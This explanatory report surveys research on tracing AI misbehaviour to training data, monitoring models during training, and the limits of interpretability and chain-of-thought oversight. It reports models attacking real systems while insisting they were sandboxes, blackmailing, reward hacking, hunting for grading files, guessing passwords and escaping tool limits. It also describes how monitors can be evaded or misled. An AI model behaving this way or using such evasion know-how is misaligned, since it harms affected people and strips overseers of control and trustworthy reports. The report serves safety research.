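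Most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Language models graded most of the transcripts, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it, and engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate all four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The UK institute is also giving METR its transcripts. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on any of the incidents yet.

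## Tracing misbehaviour back to training

Resampling and activation readings can help explain how a model came to attack a real company in one session, but not why training produced a model that would do so. For example, Anthropic's attribution graph explains how Claude Opus 4.6 came to misreport the rigged calculator's result, but nobody has published the training examples that gave it this habit. To establish the cause, researchers have to find the suspect data, remove or change it, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour goes away. Unlike with emergent misalignment, they have rarely done this for misbehaviour that arose by accident.

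### English questions, Russian answers

Anthropic found one accidental cause of misbehaviour while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early training snapshots sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka did not appear to be the trigger, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

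They then examined five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly named the new language well before the switch. The descriptions rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so random confabulation can't explain the pattern. The model seemed to have inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user was not a native English speaker.

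This suggested that the training data contained foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English, with the answers left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could predict the answers better by guessing the original language from traces in the English. The team searched for such pairs and found them. It did not retrain the model without them, so the evidence for this explanation is that the search confirmed an unusual prediction. That is still good evidence, since few people would have thought to look for such pairs without the NLA.

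The same team investigated "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, even though its working always gave 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and they report that the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to its source in the training data. In both cases the faulty examples were plainly wrong on inspection. A slight bias spread over thousands of acceptable examples would be much harder to recognise.

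### Mislabelled preferences in OLMo 2

The best-tested case comes from OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data and several intermediate snapshots. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, 2026) studied a fault that appeared in the model during direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

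Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95 per cent of 100 samples when the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Across 120 real user prompts of this form, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply after DPO.

To find the responsible examples, the researchers had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the model after DPO, and only with a formatting instruction, gave a harmful answer. They ran the answers from before and after DPO through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens to get h̄, and subtracted:

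b = mean over the 150 prompts of [h̄(answer after DPO) − h̄(answer before DPO)]

This vector represents the change in behaviour. Steering the earlier model with it produced harmful answers, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, so the vector had captured the specific fault. They then computed a matching vector for each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the training data, and scored the pair by its cosine similarity with b:

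dᵢ = h̄(preferred answer) − h̄(rejected answer)

scoreᵢ = cos(b, dᵢ)

A high score means the pair pushes the model in the direction DPO changed it. In the five highest-scoring pairs, at up to 0.59, the preferred answer complied with a crude or sexual request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest, down to −0.63, the refusal was preferred. The dataset was therefore inconsistent about whether to refuse such requests. Its makers had used GPT-4o to grade answers from a pool of 20 models and took the answer with the highest grade as the preferred one. GPT-4o may have given high grades to answers that followed detailed instructions, even when a refusal would have been better.

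Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the DPO training.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers (%) | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63 | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78 | The same, and slightly worse at maths |
| Remove every pair with an answer from the four most implicated models | 84 | No significant loss at maths |

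The researchers retrained the model, so the first two rows show that these pairs contributed to the fault. Ranking the data with the vector cost about $30, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that graded each answer's toxicity. Both alternatives did better than the vector when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. The last row is weaker evidence about the cause, since each ranking method picked a different set of four models.

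Comparing activations can substitute for the gradient calculation because, according to *Concept Influence* (2026), such comparisons are a first-order approximation to influence functions, which estimate how training on an example changes a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) strengthened or weakened emergent misalignment by filtering the training data on scores of this sort, though a simple harmfulness score also identified consequential examples.

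Probe-based attribution fails when many training examples each contribute a little to a behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing up to 60,000 examples selected by this method barely reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in OLMo 3 7B, although the method did reduce other behaviours.

### Gemini's blackmail and its teacher

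Google DeepMind has tried to identify the stage of training responsible for misbehaviour before looking for particular examples. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), the company's researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. They gave them Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers, but no reinforcement learning. On tests of refusals, cheating, ethical dilemmas and awareness of being tested, these models behaved much like the released ones.

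The team had not expected this and limits the claim to Gemini. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective, in which case the result is little evidence about other developers' models. Another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, which the comparison does not show. At OpenAI, snapshots of o3 became more inclined to satisfy graders as reinforcement learning went on, so reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour.

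Removing bad examples from the SFT data often didn't reduce the misbehaviour, though it should if SFT is responsible. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) examines three of Gemini's habits: blackmailing in a version of the test used on Claude, doubting that the year is 2026, and expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's training data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to them. It acquired the first two habits from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely did not from the answers OLMo 3 had originally learned from, which came from two other models. Since the prompts were identical, the answers must have caused the difference. The choice of answers had little effect on negative emotion, which fell when OLMo's prompts replaced Gemini's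 own.

Next, they narrowed down which answers caused the blackmail. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers involved role-play. When they used Gemini's answers for those prompts and OLMo's for the rest, the model blackmailed, but when they did the reverse, it didn't. However, when they used Gemini's answers throughout and deleted those 540 prompts, blackmail hardly changed. They found the same pattern for date confusion with 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date.

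Deleting an example still leaves the model to learn from the remaining answers, which came from the same teacher and may show milder forms of the habit. Replacing the example gives the model a counterexample. This is consistent with the OLMo 2 results, where swapping labels worked better than removing pairs. Ordinary data attribution has a related weakness, because it estimates the effect of removing a few examples. If any one of several groups of examples is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one group has no effect, even though every group trains the model towards that behaviour.

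Google DeepMind thinks that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play, and that it passes this inclination on to models trained on its answers. However, training on Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that involved refusals also raised the blackmail rate, so role-play can't be the only way blackmail is passed on.

### What post-training changed in Claude

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the final model with its pretrained base model. The researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained version had misbehaved, cut them off just before the act, and had both models continue. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased most in the final model, while concealment and destructive actions decreased modestly.

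Two biases complicate this comparison. The transcripts came from post-trained models that had gone on to misbehave, which may make the final model look worse. But a base model continues whatever text it is given, and Anthropic notes that these transcripts may already have contained subtle signs of misconduct.

The researchers looked for an internal change that would explain the differences and found none. Steering with a given feature often had a different effect after post-training than before, so an increase in the feature's activity could not be interpreted the same way at both points. There was also no clear relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activity. In the GPT-4o experiments, by contrast, the toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model, but those models had received brief, narrow training rather than the long and varied post-training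 of a commercial model. The one consistent change in Mythos Preview was that persona vectors for careful traits became more active on the same text. This could help explain why destructive actions decreased but not why cheating increased.

Searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misbehaviour was much simpler and worked better. In some cases, the search found examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour. Anthropic infers that at least some of these acts come from such data and not from a general internal mechanism, but does not say how many cases the search explained. A matching phrase is also weaker evidence than retraining, because a common command may appear in the data for many reasons.

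Misbehaviour may sometimes come from something that training left out. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic considered three explanations for blackmail in the Claude 4 models. Training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the models might have generalised badly from training on other skills, or safety training might have had a gap. Anthropic favours the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat without tools, so a model given a company's email account may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems do in fiction.

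Three findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misconduct, even though none of the stories were aimed at the test scenarios. Misconduct also fell during reinforcement learning, but it should have risen if that stage had been rewarding it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that the way pretraining text portrays AI affects a model's later behaviour, and that post-training reduces but does not remove this effect.

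But a remedy that works doesn't prove what the cause was, and one of Anthropic's results fits the idea of a gap less well. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining very similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent. The model therefore seems to have lacked reasons for behaving well more than examples of it. Gemini's blackmail depended on its teacher's answers, so the same behaviour may have different origins in different models.

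### The search after the security incidents

Anthropic made its most thorough search after Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. To find where this biased reasoning came from, it first built 12 scenarios that provoked it. A grader scored each model from 1 (no bias) to 10 over 60 runs. The median score was 4 for Mythos 5, 1 for its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and 5 or more for most earlier models. Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, also had a median of 1, so the models did not improve steadily.

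The researchers then looked for biased reasoning during reinforcement learning. Classifiers flagged episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then justified circumventing it, most often on the grounds that the tests wouldn't check. In Mythos 5's training, the rate fell from 3.4 per cent of episodes early on to 2.0 per cent late. Anthropic concludes that its training tasks did not consistently encourage the habit, though the average rate doesn't rule out that a few tasks did.

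One group of tasks produced behaviour closer to that in the incidents. These tasks used mock websites, and flaws in some of them made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by guessing passwords, inventing data or paying with a colleague's card, and justified this by saying, correctly, that the site was only a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But such behaviour occurred in only about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes. In these tasks, the rate late in training was 0.14 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.21 per cent for Opus 5, which was far less biased in the 12 scenarios. Exposure to such episodes therefore can't be the whole explanation.

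More precise tools for attributing behaviour to reinforcement learning might not have settled the matter either. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known cause in a small open model by rewarding answers that contained a nonsense word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers had cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random answers had no effect, so the cause was real. Standard attribution scores appeared to find it at more than four times the chance rate, but so did ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual answers, the results changed from one training run to the next, and even between two sets of samples from the same model.

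Anthropic had more success in finding what reduces the bias. Some of its training tasks teach a model to accept limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding only an honest admission of failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without, and released the one without because staff found it more usable. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a snapshot from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, when its median bias score was 6. A copy trained from there with more tasks of this kind finished at 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

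This shows that more such training would probably have made Mythos 5 less biased, but it doesn't explain the original bias, because the snapshot already scored worse than the finished model.

Another experiment tested a suspected cause, reward hacking. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models tested, including Mythos 5, did so. Reward hacking can therefore lead to attacks of this sort, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the real ones.

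### Forecasting misalignment from the data

All these searches began after a model had misbehaved. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes predicting unintended behaviour from a dataset before anyone trains on it, and reports that neither people nor leading language models could do this reliably by reading the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such predictions in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster has to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure.

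Leading language models did poorly when simply asked, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The team got better results by splitting up the problem and combining four numbers:

p = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

Here α is how often this failure appeared after other fine-tuning runs, γ is how strongly the dataset pushes towards it, B is the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, and b is how often the model already failed before training. A language model estimates γ and B after reading another model's report on the data. The weights w come from past runs, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

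On datasets and stronger models it had not seen, this forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.134. About 22 per cent of the test cases were failures, so always predicting a 22 per cent chance of failure would give a Brier score of about 0.17. The forecaster relies almost entirely on B, which fits the finding that narrow bad training can have broad effects.

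Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean an ordinary set of 1,000 training conversations that had already passed content moderation. Models trained on the cleaned data did better on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full set. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error, and removing the same number of conversations at random sometimes worked just as well. These results all come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work for reinforcement learning, the stage in which Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's bias.

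## What becomes harder when the model is large

Predicting how a dataset will change a model has so far worked only for small fine-tuning runs. Other methods also become harder to use on large models. A commercial model such as Claude Mythos Preview changes throughout its training and writes far more text than anyone can read, and its developer keeps the weights private.

### One layer of one snapshot

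Anthropic's analyses covered several early versions of Mythos Preview, but it trained the SAE it used on activations from one layer of a single snapshot, taken during post-training. Such an SAE may have no feature for a concept that arose later or that the model represents only at another depth. It may also lack a feature for a rare concept, as Anthropic suspected was the case for grader awareness.

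More dictionaries would help, and small ones take little computing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports training one SAE on 300 million tokens in about three hours on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. An NLA takes far more computing because its last stage runs reinforcement learning on two full language models at once. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days on 16 H100s to raise the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours, nearly 200 times the SAE figure. The comparison is loose because the SAE study worked at a small scale, and neither figure is for a frontier model. The team warns that NLA training may be prohibitively slow and expensive at that size. Anthropic has nonetheless trained NLAs for Claude Opus 4.6 and an early Mythos Preview, so the computing requirements mainly restrict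 groups with fewer processors.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and the team considers anything much longer impractical. The internal research model that attacked strangers' systems spent 50,000 tokens just working out whether its internet connection was real. Describing every token of that passage would take about 25 million tokens.

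Investigators read only a sample of tokens, so they can miss a brief thought. Suppose a response has 5,000 tokens and the model represents a suspicion at 20 of them. A random sample of 50 tokens has only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of the 20 (1 − 0.996⁵⁰). Sampling may partly explain why the NLA found less test awareness in the blackmail scenario than Opus 4.6 openly expressed.

To reduce the number of descriptions needed, Bazzani and Mossing averaged Qwen3-8B's activations over windows of neighbouring tokens and described only the averages. With a window of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs about 160 descriptions. They tested this on clerical tasks in which a necessary tool was broken and Qwen invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, so averaging helped until the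 window grew longer than the passage. They also tested models trained to keep a secret word. Descriptions of these models reveal the word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and a wider window made it harder to find. An investigator who doesn't know what she is looking for can't know which window size to choose.

Reading a single layer also loses information. On six of the secret-word models, an NLA trained on layer 24 found the word more reliably when Bazzani and Mossing gave it an activation from an earlier layer. A version that takes in 28 layers at once did better on these models, and about as well or better on their other tests. Longer training was less dependable. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps, but some then got worse while the reconstruction score kept rising.

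Developers can at least reuse an NLA as a model changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model without retraining, and that reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model tested. One model doesn't establish a trend, but the exception matters for auditing commercial systems, which are often large. Fraser-Taliente's team also saw good transfer between versions of Claude, though it did not study this carefully.

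Some information may escape any method that puts activations into words. The same team gives the example of a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it, and an NLA might be unable to name it too.

### Monitoring a model while it trains

SAE features are much cheaper to compute than descriptions, so Anthropic used them to monitor Mythos Preview's post-training. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used them to pick out matching features. The researchers added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. They then sampled transcripts from training at intervals and recorded each feature's peak:

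mᵢ(T) = maximum of zᵢ(t) over all tokens t in transcript T

The pipeline flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of that feature's peaks in a calibration set. For example, if feature i peaks below 6 in 99 of every 100 calibration transcripts, a peak of 7 triggers a flag, even if the feature is inactive at every other token. Averaging the activation over the transcript would dilute a short episode of misconduct.

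A rule like this produces many false alarms. By construction, each feature flags about one ordinary transcript in 100, so if 50 features behaved independently, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one. The threshold is also set relative to the calibration set, so a bad behaviour that was already common there would raise the threshold and become harder to detect.

A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters so that the researchers could remove false alarms. They discarded clusters in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. They then filtered the rest for concerning behaviour and read the worst clusters themselves.

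In one episode this uncovered, Mythos Preview searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" had flagged the search. In another, the model was working in a web browser and decided its tools were not enough, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as it did so.

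A monitor reading only the text might have caught both, because the searches and commands are in the transcript. The features add more in the episode where the model emptied files it had no tool to delete, because the solution was valid and only the guilt feature suggested a problem. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode would teach the model to ignore a restriction it internally represented as morally binding, and that this lesson could spread to other behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. It is hard to say whether that worry was justified, because such features can encourage an act as well as inhibit it.

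Anthropic had never monitored features at this scale before. It sometimes fixed the training problems that the pipeline revealed, and it presents these episodes as evidence that the method is useful. They are a few examples from many, so they don't show how much misconduct went unflagged.

Even this is small compared with searches of text. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found no further incidents of similar severity. The NLA and template lens were used to study only a few incidents closely.

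### Keeping the signal out of training

Anthropic states that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. If it had penalised the model whenever a deception feature became active, the model could have avoided the penalty either by no longer deceiving or by representing deception differently, so that the feature no longer responded. In the second case, the monitor would miss the deception.

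Training a model against a probe can make the probe fail, but this may not be inevitable. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained models against probes for toxic text using two methods. The probes could still detect toxicity after preference optimisation, which rewards one answer over another, but supervised fine-tuning did not have this advantage. New probes trained after either method recovered high accuracy, so the models still represented toxicity in a form a simple classifier could detect. However, the results varied a lot during training, and a developer who kept using the old probe would not have known that it had failed.

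*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that each kind of evasion it studied left a trace that a monitor at the matching level could detect. It also warns that an intervention can look harmless over a short run but defeat its monitor over a longer one. Its results are mostly favourable, but it leaves open whether they hold for frontier models and full-length training.

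When developers fix a training task because a feature flagged it, the feature's reading also influences the model. This influence is much weaker because the model gets no reward for changing what the feature responds to. But if developers repeatedly fix only the problems the monitor detects, the problems left in training will increasingly be ones it misses.

### Beliefs nobody can observe

Many disputes about these cases concern what a model knew, and no instrument can measure a belief directly. Fraser-Taliente's team checked whether the NLA's readings changed as predicted when the evidence changed, and Anthropic's incident investigators checked whether the NLA and the template lens agreed. Either approach can show that a reading is related to the belief, but not how strong or settled the belief is.

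Agreement between tools can also be weaker evidence than it appears because, as Denamganaï notes, a verbalizer shares the priors of the model it describes. It may write what such a model would probably be thinking in that situation, relying little on the activation. Researchers also can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence.

Tools that answer direct questions are easier to mislead. Fraser-Taliente's team fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions about activations, and rewording a question shifted the scores by up to about 10 per cent. These models also confidently made up answers, because the question gave them material for a plausible one. The team therefore gives more weight to a description that raises a subject unprompted.

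A belief should also predict what a model would do if circumstances changed, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than a method that read only the transcript. Editing the prompt and rerunning the model answers the question directly, which is why the Mythos 5 investigation relied so heavily on resampling.

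### Models that grade other models

Claude models do much of the work in Anthropic's investigations. They write the summaries that NLAs first train on and grade transcripts of the security incidents, and staff can't check every grade.

Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, and a little arithmetic shows why. If p is the true rate of some behaviour, s the share of real cases the grader catches and f the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags, then

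measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a behaviour with a true rate of 2 per cent will have a measured rate of 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate. If an edit to the transcript raises the true rate to 50 per cent, the measured rate will be 47.5 per cent. The measured difference of 40.8 points is a fair estimate of the real 48, although the 6.7 per cent figure on its own is badly wrong.

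This comparison works only if the grader makes the same errors in both conditions. The errors can differ when an edit changes how persuasive the model's reasoning is, because that reasoning can mislead a grader, as Mythos 5's arguments misled a monitor. A grader may also give wrong answers for its own reasons, as Mythos Preview did when it mislabelled ethical refusals.

Grading a model's outputs with a related model adds another risk. The UK AI Security Institute warns that models of the same family may have similar blind spots, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a review of research on written reasoning in the Brazilian magazine Exame. If Claude tends to find a certain excuse convincing, a Claude grader may accept it. Grading the same outputs with another company's model would be a simple check.

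### Who can open the model

Only the developers of the largest commercial models, and outsiders they invite, can read those models' activations. Every feature and NLA reading from Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in these cases comes from Anthropic. Others can use the published transcript of the PyPI incident to check how Anthropic interpreted the model's text, but not what Anthropic's tools found inside the model.

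Developers set the terms on which invited outsiders work. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the British institute to use only OpenAI models to process its models' full reasoning, and that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also exposed the institute to the shared blind spots it had warned about.

Open models make up for some of this. Fraser-Taliente's team released its training code and NLAs for several open models, and anyone can try them on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Outsiders have used these releases to measure confabulation and to compare NLAs with other tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* reports that NLAs beat a black-box method at detecting emergent misalignment but fell short of the best model-diffing methods. Open models have also let other groups reproduce emergent misalignment and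 the effect of desperation on cheating.

Outsiders can test whether a method works and whether a general effect exists, but not whether Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts about its simulation, because no open model has produced that incident. Tests built for small models may not work on large ones either. Qwen3-8B dated books better with NLA descriptions, but Claude Opus 4.8 does so well from the text alone that the same test can reveal little hidden knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing advise choosing new attributes for each model.

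### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Given these obstacles, researchers disagree about how much effort to put into understanding a model's internals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to simpler methods, which it judges by results on concrete tasks. Barez and colleagues call this the pragmatic orientation, which measures progress on proxy tasks (smaller problems that stand in for the real one). The ambitious orientation instead aims for a complete account of how a model works.

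Several of the cases support the pragmatists' view. Rewording the instructions was enough to explain most of Gemini's shutdown resistance, and searching the training data explained some of Mythos Preview's misconduct that comparing its internals had not. On AuditBench, black-box tools did best. Barez's survey also lists risks of mechanistic research, including diverting resources from other safety work and creating false confidence through partial or mistaken explanations.

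The case for studying large models mechanistically is that behavioural methods may never expose some misconduct. According to the survey, refusal training and adversarial testing are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while its developers are checking and pursues other aims later. Proxy tasks are of little use here, since a model trained to deceive may not resemble one that became deceptive on its own. The survey says it is unclear whether mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures, and warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain may widen as models grow.

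When examining the incidents, Anthropic's investigators put the most trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They were less certain about resampling and interpretability, whose results depend on details of the set-up. This preference is sensible, but it has a weakness in the case that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5's written reasoning led the company to its mistaken first account, and experiments that altered the transcript did the most to overturn that account.

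### When visible reasoning says less

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called models that reason in human language a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor can read their intentions. They warned that the opportunity was fragile and asked developers to consider how their choices affected it.

The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew partly on interviews with 25 experts to examine how this and other kinds of oversight might weaken. In its tests of new models, the institute then tracked the properties that oversight depends on. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

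The clearest change is in how much a model can work out without writing anything down. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The hardest problems that previously tested models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also plan without writing the plan down, although solving maths problems this way doesn't show that it would.

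The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The tests measure whether models can do this when explicitly instructed, and the institute has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

A model's visible reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. Exame describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and the open model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava later argued that this measure is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

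In a British test, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse at monitoring GPT-6 Astra when it could read the model's full reasoning. It missed 19 per cent of the records containing a violation when it saw only actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the reasoning. OpenAI did not report how many records the test used or explain the result, so it may not generalise. Exame also cites research in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor of actions alone had missed.

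This strengthens the argument for examining the model's internals, but the pragmatists' methods have the same problem. Pragmatists usually form hypotheses by reading the chain of thought, and prompt edits can only test a hypothesis that somebody already has. An NLA could suggest new hypotheses if it can describe reasoning that the model never writes down. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by making Qwen3-8B answer maths problems immediately, without showing any working, and checking whether the NLA's descriptions named a plausible technique. The descriptions improved early in the NLA's training and then got worse, even as they became better for reconstructing the activation. The training reward measures reconstruction, and including the steps behind an answer may improve it too little for the NLA to learn to describe them.
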